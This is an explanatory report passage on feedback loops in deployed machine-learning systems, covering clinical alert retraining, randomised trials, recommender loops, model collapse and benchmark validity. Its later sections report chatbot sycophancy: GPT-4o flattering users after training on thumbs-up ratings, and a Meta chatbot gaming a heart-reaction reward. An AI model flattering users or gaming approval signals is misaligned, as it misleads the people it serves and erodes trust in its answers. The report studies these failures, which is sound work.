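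*Error Amplification When Updating Deployed Machine Learning Models* (Adam, Chang and colleagues, 2022) also examined ways to slow this decline, which a silent trial cannot reveal. The threshold with the best initial balance between missed deaths and false alarms wrongly flagged 19% of survivors. A threshold that wrongly flagged only 9% of them was slightly worse at first but better in the long run. Simulated clinicians who caught half of the false alarms at random slowed the decline more than a stricter threshold that produced half as many false alarms.

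In *Real-world usage diminishes validity of Artificial Intelligence tools*, Vaid, Sawant and colleagues (2022) used hospital records from New York and Boston to simulate a mortality model whose warnings prevent some deaths. Even when only 5% of correct warnings prevented a death, one round of retraining reduced the model's AUC from 0.82 to 0.74. With the threshold set to catch 90% of deaths, the share of survivors the model did not flag fell from 44% to 27%. Performance then roughly levelled off. In the version published in 2023, this share fell by between 9% and 39% of its original value after one retraining, according to ACP Internist.

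A system can also spoil the data used to train later models. Vaid and colleagues simulated a model that warned of kidney injury, which often precedes death. Of 1,074 deaths in the records, 404 followed a kidney injury. When half of the correct warnings worked, 185 patients who would have died survived. A new mortality model trained on the altered records correctly left 54% of survivors unflagged instead of 63%. In a third simulation, two models ran at once, and acting on one model's prediction affected patients before staff used the other's. Each model reduced the other's effective accuracy by 1% to 28%, according to ACP Internist.

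### Following 100 alerts in Toronto

These simulations relied on an assumption about how often a warning changes an outcome. St. Michael's Hospital in Toronto has tried to measure this for CHARTWatch, a model that has warned staff about deteriorating patients on its medical wards since October 2020. *Change in machine learning model performance upon retraining after deployment* (Colacci, Adam and colleagues, 2025) reports on 100 consecutive alerts, which researchers followed by surveying clinicians and reading patients' charts. Clinicians had already expected 36 of the alerts, agreed with another 30 and disagreed with 34. They were more likely to act on an alert when they agreed with it.

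The researchers then simulated retraining with rates based on what they had observed. The closest scenario assumed that about one in ten alerts saved a patient from the predicted outcome, and each retraining changed the AUC by less than 2%. Colacci and colleagues warn that these changes add up. The estimate is much more reassuring than the earlier simulation's drop from 0.82 to 0.74, but that simulation differed in more than its success rate. It also assumed that staff neglected some patients whom the model had correctly rated safe, and that 1% of these patients came to harm as a result.

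The Toronto estimate depends on judging, for each alert, whether the patient would have deteriorated without it. Nobody can observe that for an individual patient, and 100 alerts is a small sample. The estimate is still better evidence than an assumed rate, and a hospital could repeat the exercise in a few weeks.

### Comparing outcomes with and without the system

A hospital can find out whether CHARTWatch saves lives only by comparing groups of patients. Verma and others (2024) found that 1.6% of patients on the medical wards died without receiving palliative care after launch, compared with 2.1% before. After adjustment, the relative fall was 26% (95% confidence interval 0% to 45%). But deaths also fell slightly on wards without the system. When the researchers subtracted that trend, the estimated fall was 21%, with an interval from a 50% fall to a 24% rise. The system may well save lives,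 but the study can't rule out that it makes no difference.

Randomisation removes the need to guess at the trend. Wilson and others (2021) randomised 6,030 patients with acute kidney injury at six American hospitals, so that doctors received an electronic alert for only half of them. Within two weeks, 21.3% of patients with alerts got worse, needed dialysis or died, compared with 20.9% of those without. Prediction errors don't explain the lack of benefit, because the alerts reported an injury that blood tests had already revealed. At the two non-teaching hospitals, 15.6% of patients with alerts died, compared with 8.6% of those without. This difference may be partly due to chance, because only 765 patients were treated there, but testing the alerts' accuracy could not have revealed it.

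An organisation can randomise at several levels. Randomising individual patients gives the most precise estimate for a given number of people, but the system may also affect patients in the comparison group, which is called spillover. Suppose 10% of patients die without alerts and 8% die with them. If nurses learn from the alerts what to look for and apply this to everyone, deaths in the comparison group may fall to 9%, and the trial will show half of the true benefit. Spillover can also exaggerate a benefit. If alerts move flagged patients to the front of the queue for intensive-care beds, deaths might fall to 8% in the alert group but rise to 12% in the comparison group. The trial would show a benefit of 4 percentage points, even though as many people died as would have died without alerts.

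Randomising whole wards or hospitals keeps the groups more separate, but it requires more patients because people on the same ward tend to have similar outcomes. If each ward has *m* patients and a fraction *ρ* of the variation in outcomes lies between wards, the trial needs 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ* times as many patients as one that randomises individuals. With wards of 100 patients and a *ρ* of 0.02, a trial that would need 690 patients per group under individual randomisation needs about 2,060, or 21 wards per group. Randomising staff is a compromise between the two, and works best when each patient deals with only one member of staff.

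If managers want every ward to have the system eventually, they can introduce it in stages and choose the order at random. The analyst then compares wards with and without the system in the same month, so an outbreak of flu affects both groups. The comparison ends when the last ward joins, so the outcome must be measurable before then. The team should also avoid retraining the model during the rollout, or the result will mix the effects of different versions.

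Balcarcel and colleagues note that such trials can take years, and the model may be out of date by the time they finish. This is a good reason to start the trial at launch, when some wards would be waiting for the system anyway.

### The Dane County trial

The first randomised trial of the Public Safety Assessment, a widely used American pretrial score, took place in Dane County, Wisconsin. The score estimates whether a defendant will miss a hearing or commit a new crime, and comes with a recommendation about release. Case numbers determined whether the judge received the score. Imai and others (2023) analysed about 1,900 cases from the trial's preliminary data, using only each person's first arrest so that one case could not affect another involving the same person.

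Giving the judge the score had little overall effect on the judge's decisions or on what defendants did afterwards. There were tentative signs that it made decisions more lenient for women and stricter for men with high scores, which would widen an existing gap between the sexes. The score had little effect on racial differences. For an outcome that occurs in a quarter of cases, a trial of this size has a margin of error of about 4 percentage points, so it could easily have missed a modest effect.

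The trial also made it possible to compare the accuracy of decisions without knowing how every defendant would have behaved if released. An invented example with 1,000 cases in each group shows how:

| | Released without cash bail | Later misconduct | No misconduct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge sees the score | 700 | 100 | 600 |
| Judge does not see it | 650 | 90 | 560 |

Nobody knows how many people in each group would behave well if released without bail, but randomisation makes this number, *n*, about the same in both groups. The judge imposed bail unnecessarily on *n* − 600 people with the score and *n* − 560 without it, so the score prevents 40 unnecessary bail decisions whatever *n* is. It also adds 10 releases that end in misconduct. The score therefore does more good than harm if one case of misconduct is less than four times as serious as one unnecessary bail decision.

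Ben-Michael and others (2024) applied this reasoning to the real trial and found that the recommendations did not make the judge's cash bail decisions more accurate. Following the score instead of the judge would have made them less accurate. The New York study had suggested that a model could rank defendants better than judges did. Both results can be true because the New York model drew on hundreds of thousands of local cases, while the Dane County score was a simple national formula. The trial has the advantage of measuring what happened when a judge used the score.

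### Testing whether predictions change outcomes

A trial measures the effect of the entire system. An organisation may also want to know whether the prediction itself changes the outcome, since that determines whether it can safely retrain on its own records. It can't find this out by comparing people with high and low predictions, because if the model is useful, their outcomes will differ even if the prediction has no effect.

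*Actions Have Consequences* recommends assigning predictions at random. Each case gets a prediction of 0 or 1 by the toss of a coin, and the analyst uses a chi-squared test to check whether outcomes differ between the two groups. If the outcome rates are *α*₀ and *α*₁, the number of cases required in each group is

*N* = 3.841 × (2(*α*₀ + *α*₁) − (*α*₀ + *α*₁)²) / (2(*α*₀ − *α*₁)²)

where 3.841 is the test's cut-off at the 5% significance level. For rates of 10% and 15%, *N* is about 336. For 10% and 11%, it is about 7,200.

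These figures are too low for planning a study. They give the sample size at which a typical result would land exactly on the cut-off, so a study of that size would miss a real effect about half the time. An 80% chance of detection requires about twice as many cases per group, or roughly 690 and 14,700 respectively.

The method also assumes that predictions push everyone's outcome in the same direction. If a high score prompts useful help for half the people and discourages the other half, the effects may cancel out in the average, so finding no average difference doesn't prove that predictions have no influence. Outcomes can also be slow to appear. A lender, for example, might wait years to learn who defaults.

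*Actions Have Consequences* applied the test to data from ZOZOTOWN, a Japanese fashion website that had placed some recommended items at random. The test detected an effect of position on clicks in the men's data (*p* = 0.014) but not in the women's (*p* = 0.87). The men's effect was so small that the test detected it in only about half of samples of 100,000. Position on a page is only a stand-in for a prediction, and the paper's authors knew of no dataset built to study the question directly.

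Inventing scores for patients or defendants would be dangerous. A safer test is to randomise only near the threshold. The kidney hospital could randomly choose whether to flag patients with scores between 18% and 22%. Doctors would have little reason to prefer flagging or not flagging these patients, but the result would apply only to borderline cases.

### Keeping records fit for retraining

If the test finds an effect, the organisation needs another way to learn what would happen without the system, and a hold-out group shows this directly. The organisation hides the scores for a random share of cases, and staff handle those cases as usual. For the kidney patients, the hospital only needs to hold out people the model would flag, because the others get no extra treatment, so their records are unaffected. If it holds out 10% of the flagged patients, it should count each of them ten times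 in retraining and leave out the flagged patients it treated.

The same patients also reveal the system's effect on outcomes, but they bear a cost:

| Share of flagged patients held out | Patients a year | Extra cases of kidney failure | 95% confidence interval if 30% have the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50 | 7.5 | 17–43% |
| 10% | 100 | 15 | 21–39% |
| 20% | 200 | 30 | 24–36% |

With only 50 patients, the hospital could not be sure that the true risk was above its 20% treatment threshold. It could combine several years of data if other care had not changed much.

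An easier option is to record who received treatment, but simple uses of this record can fail. Vaid and colleagues tried adding a column to mark patients whose care the model had influenced, and also tried removing those patients from the data. Neither method fully restored the retrained mortality model's performance. Removing every treated patient also leaves few of the high-risk cases that are most important for training the model.

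Colacci and colleagues tested a narrower rule that removes only the alerted patients who did not have the predicted outcome, since the alert might have prevented it. They suggest this may help, but it would distort the predicted probabilities. Of the 1,000 flagged kidney patients, 150 have kidney failure despite treatment. Removing the other 850 would leave only patients with kidney failure, so the model would learn a risk of 100% for this group. An analyst who checked only the AUC might not notice the distortion.

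A more careful approach is to model the risk under a stated treatment policy. Suppose doctors now treat 80% of flagged patients, and kidney failure occurs in 15% of those treated and 30% of those untreated. Before launch, doctors treated only 20% of such patients.

- Ordinary retraining learns 0.8 × 15% + 0.2 × 30% = 18%, which is below the threshold.
- The risk under the old practice is 0.2 × 15% + 0.8 × 30% = 27%.
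- The risk with no treatment is 30%.

Boeken and colleagues develop a general version of the second calculation. It requires the hospital to record, both before and after launch, every route by which the system affects the outcome. If an alert also led nurses to check patients more often, recording drug treatment alone would not be enough.

The third figure is reliable only if treated and untreated patients with the same recorded features were equally ill. If doctors mainly left patients untreated when they looked well, perhaps only 20% of the untreated would have kidney failure, and the hospital would underestimate the risk for everyone else. Balcarcel and colleagues therefore prefer to build such models on data from randomised trials. The hospital can instead use a small hold-out group to check whether the modelled figure is about right.

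Each of these methods needs a log of scores and decisions from the first day. In Mount Sinai's *What Is the Impact of Predictive AI in the Health Care Setting?*, Akhil Vaid recommends that health systems promptly start tracking the patients whom predictions affect.

### Who can fairly go without the system

The objection that hold-out groups deny people something that might help them is weak before a trial, because nobody yet knows whether the system helps. The kidney alerts show that a sensible warning may do nothing or cause harm. The objection is also weak when help is scarce. If a school has 100 tutoring places and 300 pupils who need one, filling some of the places by the old rule still gives 100 pupils a tutor.

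The objection becomes much stronger once a trial has shown a benefit. The hospital in the table would then knowingly accept 15 cases of kidney failure a year to keep its model up to date. It could model the untreated risk instead, or use a temporary hold-out only when it has reason to think the risk has changed. It could also exempt the patients at greatest risk, although it would then learn nothing about them. An ethics committee should decide whether patients need to give consent, and an independent group should check the results and be able to stop the hold-out early.

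When a model leads doctors to withhold treatment, the hold-out group consists of people who still receive it, and they may be better off than everyone else. The cancer centre would continue to treat a random half of the first group. By the formula for random predictions, detecting even a difference as large as 50% versus 60% requires about 190 patients in each group for a 50% chance of success, and almost 390 for an 80% chance. With 100 such patients a year, the centre would need nearly eight years to reach the 80% level, so it would have to run the study jointly with other hospitals.

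*Artificial intelligence and medical futility* suggests learning without a trial by looking for patients whom doctors treated despite a poor prediction. Such patients are useful evidence that the prediction can be wrong. But doctors probably chose them because they looked stronger than their scores implied, so their survival rate will overstate what treatment would do for the rest. *The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* points out that a prediction can block learning even when it doesn't change the patient's outcome. If doctors stop treating a patient who would have died anyway, nobody can tell that death from one that treatment would have prevented.

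### When to withdraw a system

Before launch, the organisation should write down what would make it stop using the system. Some faults justify switching it off at once, such as scores attached to the wrong patients or a sudden rise in deaths among people who lost a treatment because of the model. If accuracy falls, the organisation should investigate before deciding. The analyst should check whether the inputs have changed, then whether staff are treating more of the flagged people and whether those people are doing better. If the kidney hospital withdrew its model because the model predicted twice as many cases as occurred, the withdrawal would cause 150 more cases a year.

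Steady accuracy does not justify keeping a system. Van Amsterdam and colleagues observe in a 2023 preprint that American and European regulators plan to monitor medical AI mainly by its predictive performance, which would not protect patients from a harmful self-fulfilling prophecy. A hospital should also track how many people in each risk group receive treatment and what happens to them.

When a trial finds no significant effect, the decision to keep or withdraw the system depends on the confidence interval. Suppose a system has to prevent at least one death per 100 patients to justify its cost. If the interval runs from 0.3 deaths prevented to 0.2 caused, the hospital should withdraw the system. If it runs from three deaths prevented to one caused, the trial was too small to decide, and the hospital has to weigh a longer trial against the risk to patients in the meantime.

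Withdrawing an alert system can also do harm, because nurses who have relied on it for three years may have stopped making the checks it replaced. The hospital therefore needs to restore those checks first. It can then switch the system off ward by ward, in random order, and compare outcomes as it would during a staggered launch. If patients do worse on the wards where the system is off, the hospital can turn it back on.

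## Systems that learn from their users and from their own output

A hospital might retrain its model once a year, while a video service can retrain its recommender, the model that chooses what each user sees, every day on millions of clicks. Chatbots learn from users' ratings, and chatbot-written text can end up in the training data of later models. These feedback loops work like the earlier ones, but they repeat faster and reach far more people before anyone measures the effects.

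### Clicks depend on what people see

Suppose a news site shows article A on 9,000 visits and article B on 1,000. Readers click on A 10% of the time and on B 15% of the time, so A gets 900 clicks and B gets 150. If the site trains its recommender on the number of clicks, the recommender will keep favouring A, even though readers who see B are more likely to click on it. A will then get more clicks in the next batch of data too, and B will never catch up.

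Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2017), in *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, simulated how such a loop develops among 100 users, with ten new items arriving each round. Four recommenders ranked the items, one by popularity, one by the items' attributes, one by friends' choices, and one by patterns in everyone's past choices. Two more served as benchmarks, one ranking items at random and the other by exactly how much each user would enjoy them. In each round, every user chose one item based on its appeal and its place in the list. An item in second place had to be about 1.7 times as appealing as the top item to be chosen over it.

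In a simulation, Chaney and colleagues trained recommenders once, after 50 rounds, and users' choices became slightly more alike and then recovered. When they retrained after every round, all four ordinary recommenders made users' choices more alike than a perfect recommender did, and the effect kept growing without making users better off. They compared against a perfect recommender because people with the same tastes should choose some of the same things. The users who benefited least tended to be those whose choices had become most like their nearest neighbour's. The users' tastes were invented and never changed, so the simulation can't show how much real users lose.

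The loop also distorts tests on old data. A recommender that resembles the old one will do well on clicks that the old one produced, so a company may reject a better alternative. Chaney and colleagues cite MovieLens as an example, a film website whose public datasets researchers often use to compare recommenders. The site recommends films by comparing users' past behaviour, so methods that do the same will probably look better on its data.

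### Random exposure and reweighting

Dividing clicks by displays would show that B is more popular than A only if the site had shown both articles in similar positions to similar readers. If A usually appears at the top of the page, its position brings it extra clicks, as the experiment with Google's results showed. If the site shows B only to people likely to enjoy it, its 15% click rate is higher than it would be among other readers.

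The site can solve both problems by choosing the article in one slot at random and recording each article's probability of selection. It then divides each article's clicks by that probability. If A had a 90% chance of appearing and B a 10% chance, the estimates for 10,000 visits are:

- Article A: 900 / 0.9 = 1,000 clicks
- Article B: 150 / 0.1 = 1,500 clicks

This is the same reweighting as for the randomly approved borrowers, and it becomes unreliable when an article rarely appears. If B appeared on only 1% of visits, the estimate would rest on about 15 clicks from 100 displays. The 95% confidence interval for its click rate would run from about 8% to 22%, so B might be less popular than A.

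Random exposure usually does much less harm here than in lending, since a dull article wastes only a few seconds of a reader's time. A platform should still exclude dangerous material from the random selection. In a preliminary test, Chaney and colleagues found that reweighting made simulated users better off and their choices less alike.

### Engagement and what users say they want

Even a perfect correction for exposure reveals only what people click on. In 2023, Twitter ranked tweets by predicting ten kinds of engagement, such as replying to a tweet or lingering on it for two minutes. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) tested whether this ranking gave people what they said they wanted.

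In February 2023, they recruited 806 American users and collected the top ten tweets that the algorithm had chosen for each person. They also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts that the person followed. Each user then answered questions about all of these tweets in random order. The table gives the difference between the algorithm's choices and the recent tweets, in standard deviations:

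| What users reported | Difference |
|---|---|
| Wanting to see such tweets, all subjects | +0.06 |
| Wanting to see such tweets, politics only | −0.18 |
| Anger expressed by the author, all subjects | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed by the author, politics only | +0.75 |
| Hostility towards the other political side | +0.24 |
| Feeling better about the other side after reading | −0.17 |

In earlier experiments at Twitter, the algorithm had made people spend more time on the site. Time spent would therefore have been a misleading measure of whether users wanted the political tweets they saw.

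Stated preferences have drawbacks too. When the researchers ranked the same tweets by users' answers, anger and hostility fell, but mostly because tweets from the other side disappeared, along with attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as before. The new ranking had only about 20 tweets per person to choose from, so a platform with millions of tweets might do better.

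The study captured a single moment, so it did not measure a feedback loop. Feedback may already have affected its baseline, because people follow accounts that the algorithm has shown them and authors may learn to write the kind of posts it promotes. In that case, the algorithm's total effect on what people see could be larger than the table suggests. It is doubtful that the algorithm changes people's attitudes for long. Milli and colleagues cite experiments on Facebook and Instagram, lasting up to three months, that found no significant effect of the ranking algorithms on hostility between political camps.

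### How GPT-4o became sycophantic

ChatGPT users can rate an answer with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, that flattered people, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. Researchers call this excessive agreement sycophancy.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the company's account of an update that made its model more sycophantic. In the last stage of training, the model writes answers, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The update added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward signal, alongside changes to the model's memory and data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy.

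An invented example shows how a modest change in weights can have this effect. Suppose a candid answer scores 0.90 for quality and 0.60 for user approval, while a flattering one scores 0.60 and 0.95. If approval has weight *a* and quality has weight 1 − *a*, the totals are:

- Candid answer: 0.90 − 0.30*a*
- Flattering answer: 0.60 + 0.35*a*

The candid answer scores higher only if *a* is below about 0.46, so raising the weight on approval from 40% to 50% would make training reward the flattering answer instead.

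OpenAI's tests before launch generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. None of the tests required for launch measured sycophancy. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company gave more weight to the users' response. It completed the release on Friday 25 April. By Sunday the problem was clear, and that night OpenAI changed the instructions that the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

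This was a proxy failure. A thumbs-up records whether an answer pleased someone at the time, which is a poor measure of whether it helped them. The trial with users could not expose the fault, because OpenAI judges such trials partly by the same kind of rating.

The ratings also create a feedback loop, since people rate the answers of one version and their ratings help to train the next. If people who dislike flattery stop using the product, the remaining ratings will favour flattery even more. OpenAI withdrew the update within days, so the incident shows the effect of one round of this loop. The company's account contains no evidence that the problem had built up over several rounds.

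OpenAI has since added tests for sycophancy and said it would let problems with a model's behaviour block a launch. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and planned to give much more weight to long-term satisfaction. This change will help only if OpenAI measures satisfaction well. In experiments reported in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), people who discussed a personal conflict with a sycophantic model became less willing to resolve it. They also rated the model's answers higher, trusted it more and said they were more likely to use it again. A company that replaced thumbs-up ratings with return visits could therefore still reward sycophancy.

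### Training on heart reactions at Meta

Meta has published figures from a live test of a similar signal. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained a model to predict which of its chatbot's messages would receive a heart from the user, and then used those predictions as a reward. They randomly assigned users to one of three versions:

| Weight on predicted hearts | Change in hearts from users |
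|---|---|
| 0 | – |
| 0.1 | +9.7% |
| 0.3 | +28% |

About 0.1% of messages had received a heart before, so the 28% increase amounts to roughly three more hearts per 10,000 messages. The model's scores for helpfulness and safety fell, and helpfulness fell further with the larger weight. When the researchers optimised the model too heavily for the reward, it began ending its messages with lines such as "Bye! Sending Love!"

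Across ten versions of the chatbot, the prediction model's average score correlated closely with the actual rate of hearts (a correlation of 0.95). Han and colleagues acknowledge that the model mainly captured a positive tone and sometimes gave lower scores when the chatbot rightly refused a request. They recommend using it only alongside checks for accuracy, helpfulness and safety.

### Where sycophancy comes from

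Two studies from 2026 suggest that preference training, which many researchers have blamed for sycophancy, is only part of the explanation. In preference training, a model learns from people's choices between pairs of answers.

*Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) tested three open models after each stage of training, using three measures of sycophancy. After learning from example answers but before preference training, the models already had sycophancy scores at least 92% as high as they would have after it. Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. The models' developers used fixed sets of preferences, so the result does not contradict OpenAI's account of what happened when it added live ratings. But it does mean that removing those ratings would not eliminate sycophancy.

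*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) examined the preferences in three datasets. In the dataset with the strongest tendency to favour agreement, the preferred answer agreed more with the user 35.5% of the time and less 24.9% of the time, a gap of 10.6 points. The gaps in the other two were 8.6 and 1.5 points. Much of this was harmless, because users are often right. But for mistaken claims about morals or relationships, the gap depended heavily on the choice of raters. It was 23.4 points in a dataset of votes by ordinary users and −2.3 points in one whose annotators came from five countries.

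A slight preference can have a large effect because training amplifies it. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) analyses an idealised case, with unlimited data and perfect optimisation, in which training multiplies the odds of one kind of answer over another by e^(*δ*/*β*). Here *δ* is the difference in their rewards, and *β* sets how strongly training holds the model to its earlier behaviour.

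Suppose raters choose flattering answers over candid ones 55% of the time. In the usual model of such choices, *δ* is ln(0.55/0.45), or about 0.20. If *β* is 0.1, the odds of flattery rise about 7.4-fold, so a model that flattered 20% of the time would then flatter 65% of the time. Subtracting 0.20 from the reward for flattering answers would cancel the effect. But applying this penalty to all agreement would also teach the model to contradict people who are right.

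Personalisation can increase a chatbot's inappropriate agreement with users after training. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues placed a profile of the user before the question, such agreement rose by an average of about 7 percentage points across 14 models. An assessor should therefore test a chatbot with its memory switched on.

### What happens when models train on their own output

Models can also learn from text that earlier models wrote. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) describe a process they call model collapse. At first, the models lose rare cases from the original data. After many generations, their output varies very little and hardly resembles that data.

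In the simplest example, a model fits a bell curve to 100 real measurements by estimating their mean and variance, generates 100 new ones from that curve, and passes them to the next model, which does the same. If each model uses the standard maximum-likelihood estimate, it understates the variance slightly on average, because a sample lies closer to its own average than to the true one. With *n* samples, each round multiplies the expected variance by (*n* − 1)/*n*. After 100 rounds with 100 samples each, the expected variance is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, of the original.

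A few runs with a large variance pull this average up, so it understates how much variance a typical run loses. The median run keeps only about 13% of its original variance. Dividing by 99 instead of 100 removes the average shrinkage, but the median run still falls to about 36%. Shumailov and colleagues prove that even with this correction, the variance eventually reaches zero.

When a model is trained repeatedly on its own output, it loses rare cases first. *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally, 2024) shows that the number of rounds before a word disappears is roughly proportional to how often it occurred in the original text, so a word that occurred five times will last about a hundredth as long as one that occurred 500 times.

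Shumailov and colleagues also tested a small language model on Wikipedia text. Each generation trained on text from the previous one, and later generations made more errors while still managing part of the task. When each generation also received a random 10% of the original text, performance fell only slightly. (That version also trained for twice as long, so the original text may not explain the whole difference.)

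### Keeping the original data

Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, object that these experiments discard most or all of the old data each time, whereas real datasets tend to grow. They compared the two practices in linear regression, where an exact answer is possible. If *E* is the error of the first model, trained on real data, the error of the *n*th model is:

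- Replacing the data each round: *E* × *n*
- Keeping all the data: *E* × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/*n*²)

The sum in the second line never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64, because the *i*th batch makes up 1/*i* of the data and its noise therefore adds only *E*/*i*² to the squared error. After ten rounds, the squared error is ten times *E* if new data replace the old, but 1.55 times *E* if the data accumulate.

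Experiments with small language models were consistent with this. Their error rose when new text replaced the old, and stayed level or fell when the researchers kept all the text. Making the purely synthetic datasets larger slowed the rise in error but did not stop it, so the benefit of keeping everything did not come from size alone. Keeping all the data worked less well for a model that generated faces. Its error still rose slowly, and details such as glasses disappeared.

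Part of the remaining dispute is about what "model collapse" means. *Position* (2025) counts eight definitions in the literature, some of which conflict. In the regression example, accumulation prevents collapse if collapse means that the error grows without limit. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) instead defines collapse as an error much larger than the same amount of natural data would give. Ten batches of real data would have reduced the error to less than a tenth of *E*, so by this definition the model with an error of 1.55*E* has collapsed.

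In *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes*, Turgeman and Tirer (2026) study a more realistic case in which each new batch mixes real and synthetic data and nobody can tell them apart. They prove that, when the real data follow a bell curve, the estimates approach the true values as long as a fixed share of each batch is real, however small. But the estimates improve more slowly once more than half of each batch is synthetic. If 90% is synthetic, halving the squared error of the estimated mean eventually takes about 32 times as much data, compared with twice as much when most of the data are real.

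*Context Collapse* (2026) cites a less encouraging result, a proof that as little as 0.1% synthetic data can stop a model from improving as its dataset grows. That proof assumes the synthetic data come from a source whose errors never shrink, whereas Turgeman and Tirer's model improves with each round.

Synthetic data can also be useful when developers control how they produce it. *It's All Training* (2026) describes a dataset that models wrote from about 58,700 Wikipedia articles. A language model trained on it scored 16 to 17 percentage points higher on multiple-choice tests than identical models trained on ordinary Wikipedia text or educational web documents. The dataset's factual questions and answers drew on real passages, and the process ran only once, so this result does not show that a model could keep learning from its own unchecked output.

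### Finding each loop in the logs

A recommender's log should record every item shown, its position, its probability of selection, the model version and any clicks. The assessor can then measure how similar two users' choices are with the Jaccard index, which divides the number of items both chose by the number either chose. If two people watch 50 videos each and have 20 in common, the index is 20/80, or 25%. If they later watch 50 each and have 30 in common, it is 30/70, or 43%. A popular new series could cause the same rise, so the platform should keep a random group of users on a model that it does not retrain. If similarity rises only among the other users, retraining is the likely cause.

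For a chatbot, the assessor should take conversations in which the user made a checkable mistake and compare the ratings of answers that accepted the mistake with the ratings of answers that corrected it. If the accepting answers are rated higher, training on the ratings will reward sycophancy. Asking every version the same questions then shows whether sycophancy is increasing. One useful test is to describe a quarrel from each side in turn and check whether the chatbot sides with whoever is asking. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) cites a study in which 11 models did so in 48% of cases. Ratings alone are a weak basis for these checks, because most users never leave one.

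Model output is hard to recognise later, so an organisation has to label it when the model produces it. Suppose an insurer's chatbot drafts letters, staff edit and send them, and the next version learns from the letters sent. The insurer should save each draft beside the final letter to show which letters staff wrote themselves. It should also keep a dated set of letters from before the chatbot and test every new version on them.

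An average score on that test could hide the damage. If 40 of 20,000 letters concern subsidence, a chatbot that got all of them wrong would lose only 0.2 percentage points of accuracy. *SynthSentry* (2026), which describes a method for detecting synthetic text in training data, therefore favours measures that are sensitive to rare cases. The insurer could count how many kinds of claim each new training set still covers, and check any that disappear against the claims customers made. It could also train one version without the chatbot drafts that staff sent unchanged. If that version handles subsidence better, those drafts were probably displacing the staff's knowledge from the training data.

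## Judging what a benchmark of a general-purpose model measures

The insurer can test its chatbot on its own letters because it knows what the chatbot is for. The developer of the underlying language model doesn't know what the model will be used for, so it advertises the model with scores on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a method for scoring the answers. An organisation that chooses a model by these scores assumes that they measure a broad ability, such as reasoning or coding, and that this ability will make the model useful in its own work. Either assumption can be wrong, just as it was wrong to assume that health spending measured illness.

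### From a concept to a score

*Evaluating Generative AI Systems Is a Social Science Measurement Challenge*, by Hanna Wallach and colleagues, adapts a four-level scheme from social science. The background concept is everything people might mean by a term. The systematised concept is an explicit definition that connects the term to what can be observed. The instruments are the tasks, scoring rules and instructions for markers, and the measurements are the scores these instruments produce.

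Wallach and colleagues argue that developers often jump from the first level to the third. For example, the MATH paper describes mathematical reasoning in terms of problem-solving, while the FrontierMath paper refers to AI's potential contributions to research. A buyer who sees both scores under the heading "mathematical reasoning" may not realise they measure different things.

Suppose a county's social services department wants a model to summarise case files for social workers who take over a family's case. It could fill in the four levels like this:

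| Level | The department's entry |
|---|---|
| Background concept | A good summary, which might mean accurate, complete, short, clear or fair to the family |
| Systematised concept | The summary includes every fact that should affect the first visit, and nothing that the file does not support |
| Instruments | Two experienced social workers list the essential facts in each file before seeing any summary. Markers then look for missing facts and unsupported statements |
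| Measurements | The share of each model's summaries with at least one such error |

Writing the definition separately lets people without technical knowledge challenge it. A family's lawyer might point out that a summary could accurately repeat an old allegation but omit that the department had dismissed it. The department could then add dismissals to the list of essential facts before anyone runs a test.

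The department also has to decide which files the measurement should cover. *A shared standard for valid measurement of generative AI systems' capabilities*, a companion paper, offers a template for this, which is to measure the amount of a concept in a population of instances. For the department, that is the rate of serious errors in summaries of all the files transferred last year. If the department tests only short, typed files, it will learn little about 400-page files full of scanned letters.

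Finally, the department should check the measure. It could give some social workers only the summary and others the whole file, then ask both groups the same questions about the case. If social workers given summaries marked as error-free still miss important points, the definition or the marking needs to be revised.

### From a score to a claim

A buyer often has to start with a score that somebody else has published. *Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) provides a method for working out what claims such a score can support. Stanford HAI's *Validating Claims About AI* (2025) reduces this method to three questions: what is the claim, what did the developer test, and do the two match?

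The answer depends on whether the claim concerns a construct, such as reasoning, or a criterion, which one can measure directly. Take GPQA, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Different claims based on a high GPQA score need different evidence:

- **The model can answer more questions of this kind.** The questions must cover the relevant subjects, and the result must hold in the conditions where the buyer will use the model.
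- **The model will do well on another measurable task.** Scores on GPQA must predict scores on that task.
- **The model can reason like a graduate scientist.** GPQA must measure reasoning rather than memory or skill at multiple-choice tests, and its scores should agree with other good measures of reasoning.

The department can avoid the third claim. It is concerned with the error rate in summaries, which is a criterion, so it only needs to know whether models with higher GPQA scores make fewer errors. Salaudeen and colleagues quote the psychologists Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl, who wrote in 1955 that "One does not validate a test, but only a principle for making inferences." Here the inference is from a model's GPQA score to its error rate in summaries. If the department has no evidence for that inference, GPQA may help it draw up a shortlist but should not determine the purchase.

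### Common faults in 445 benchmarks

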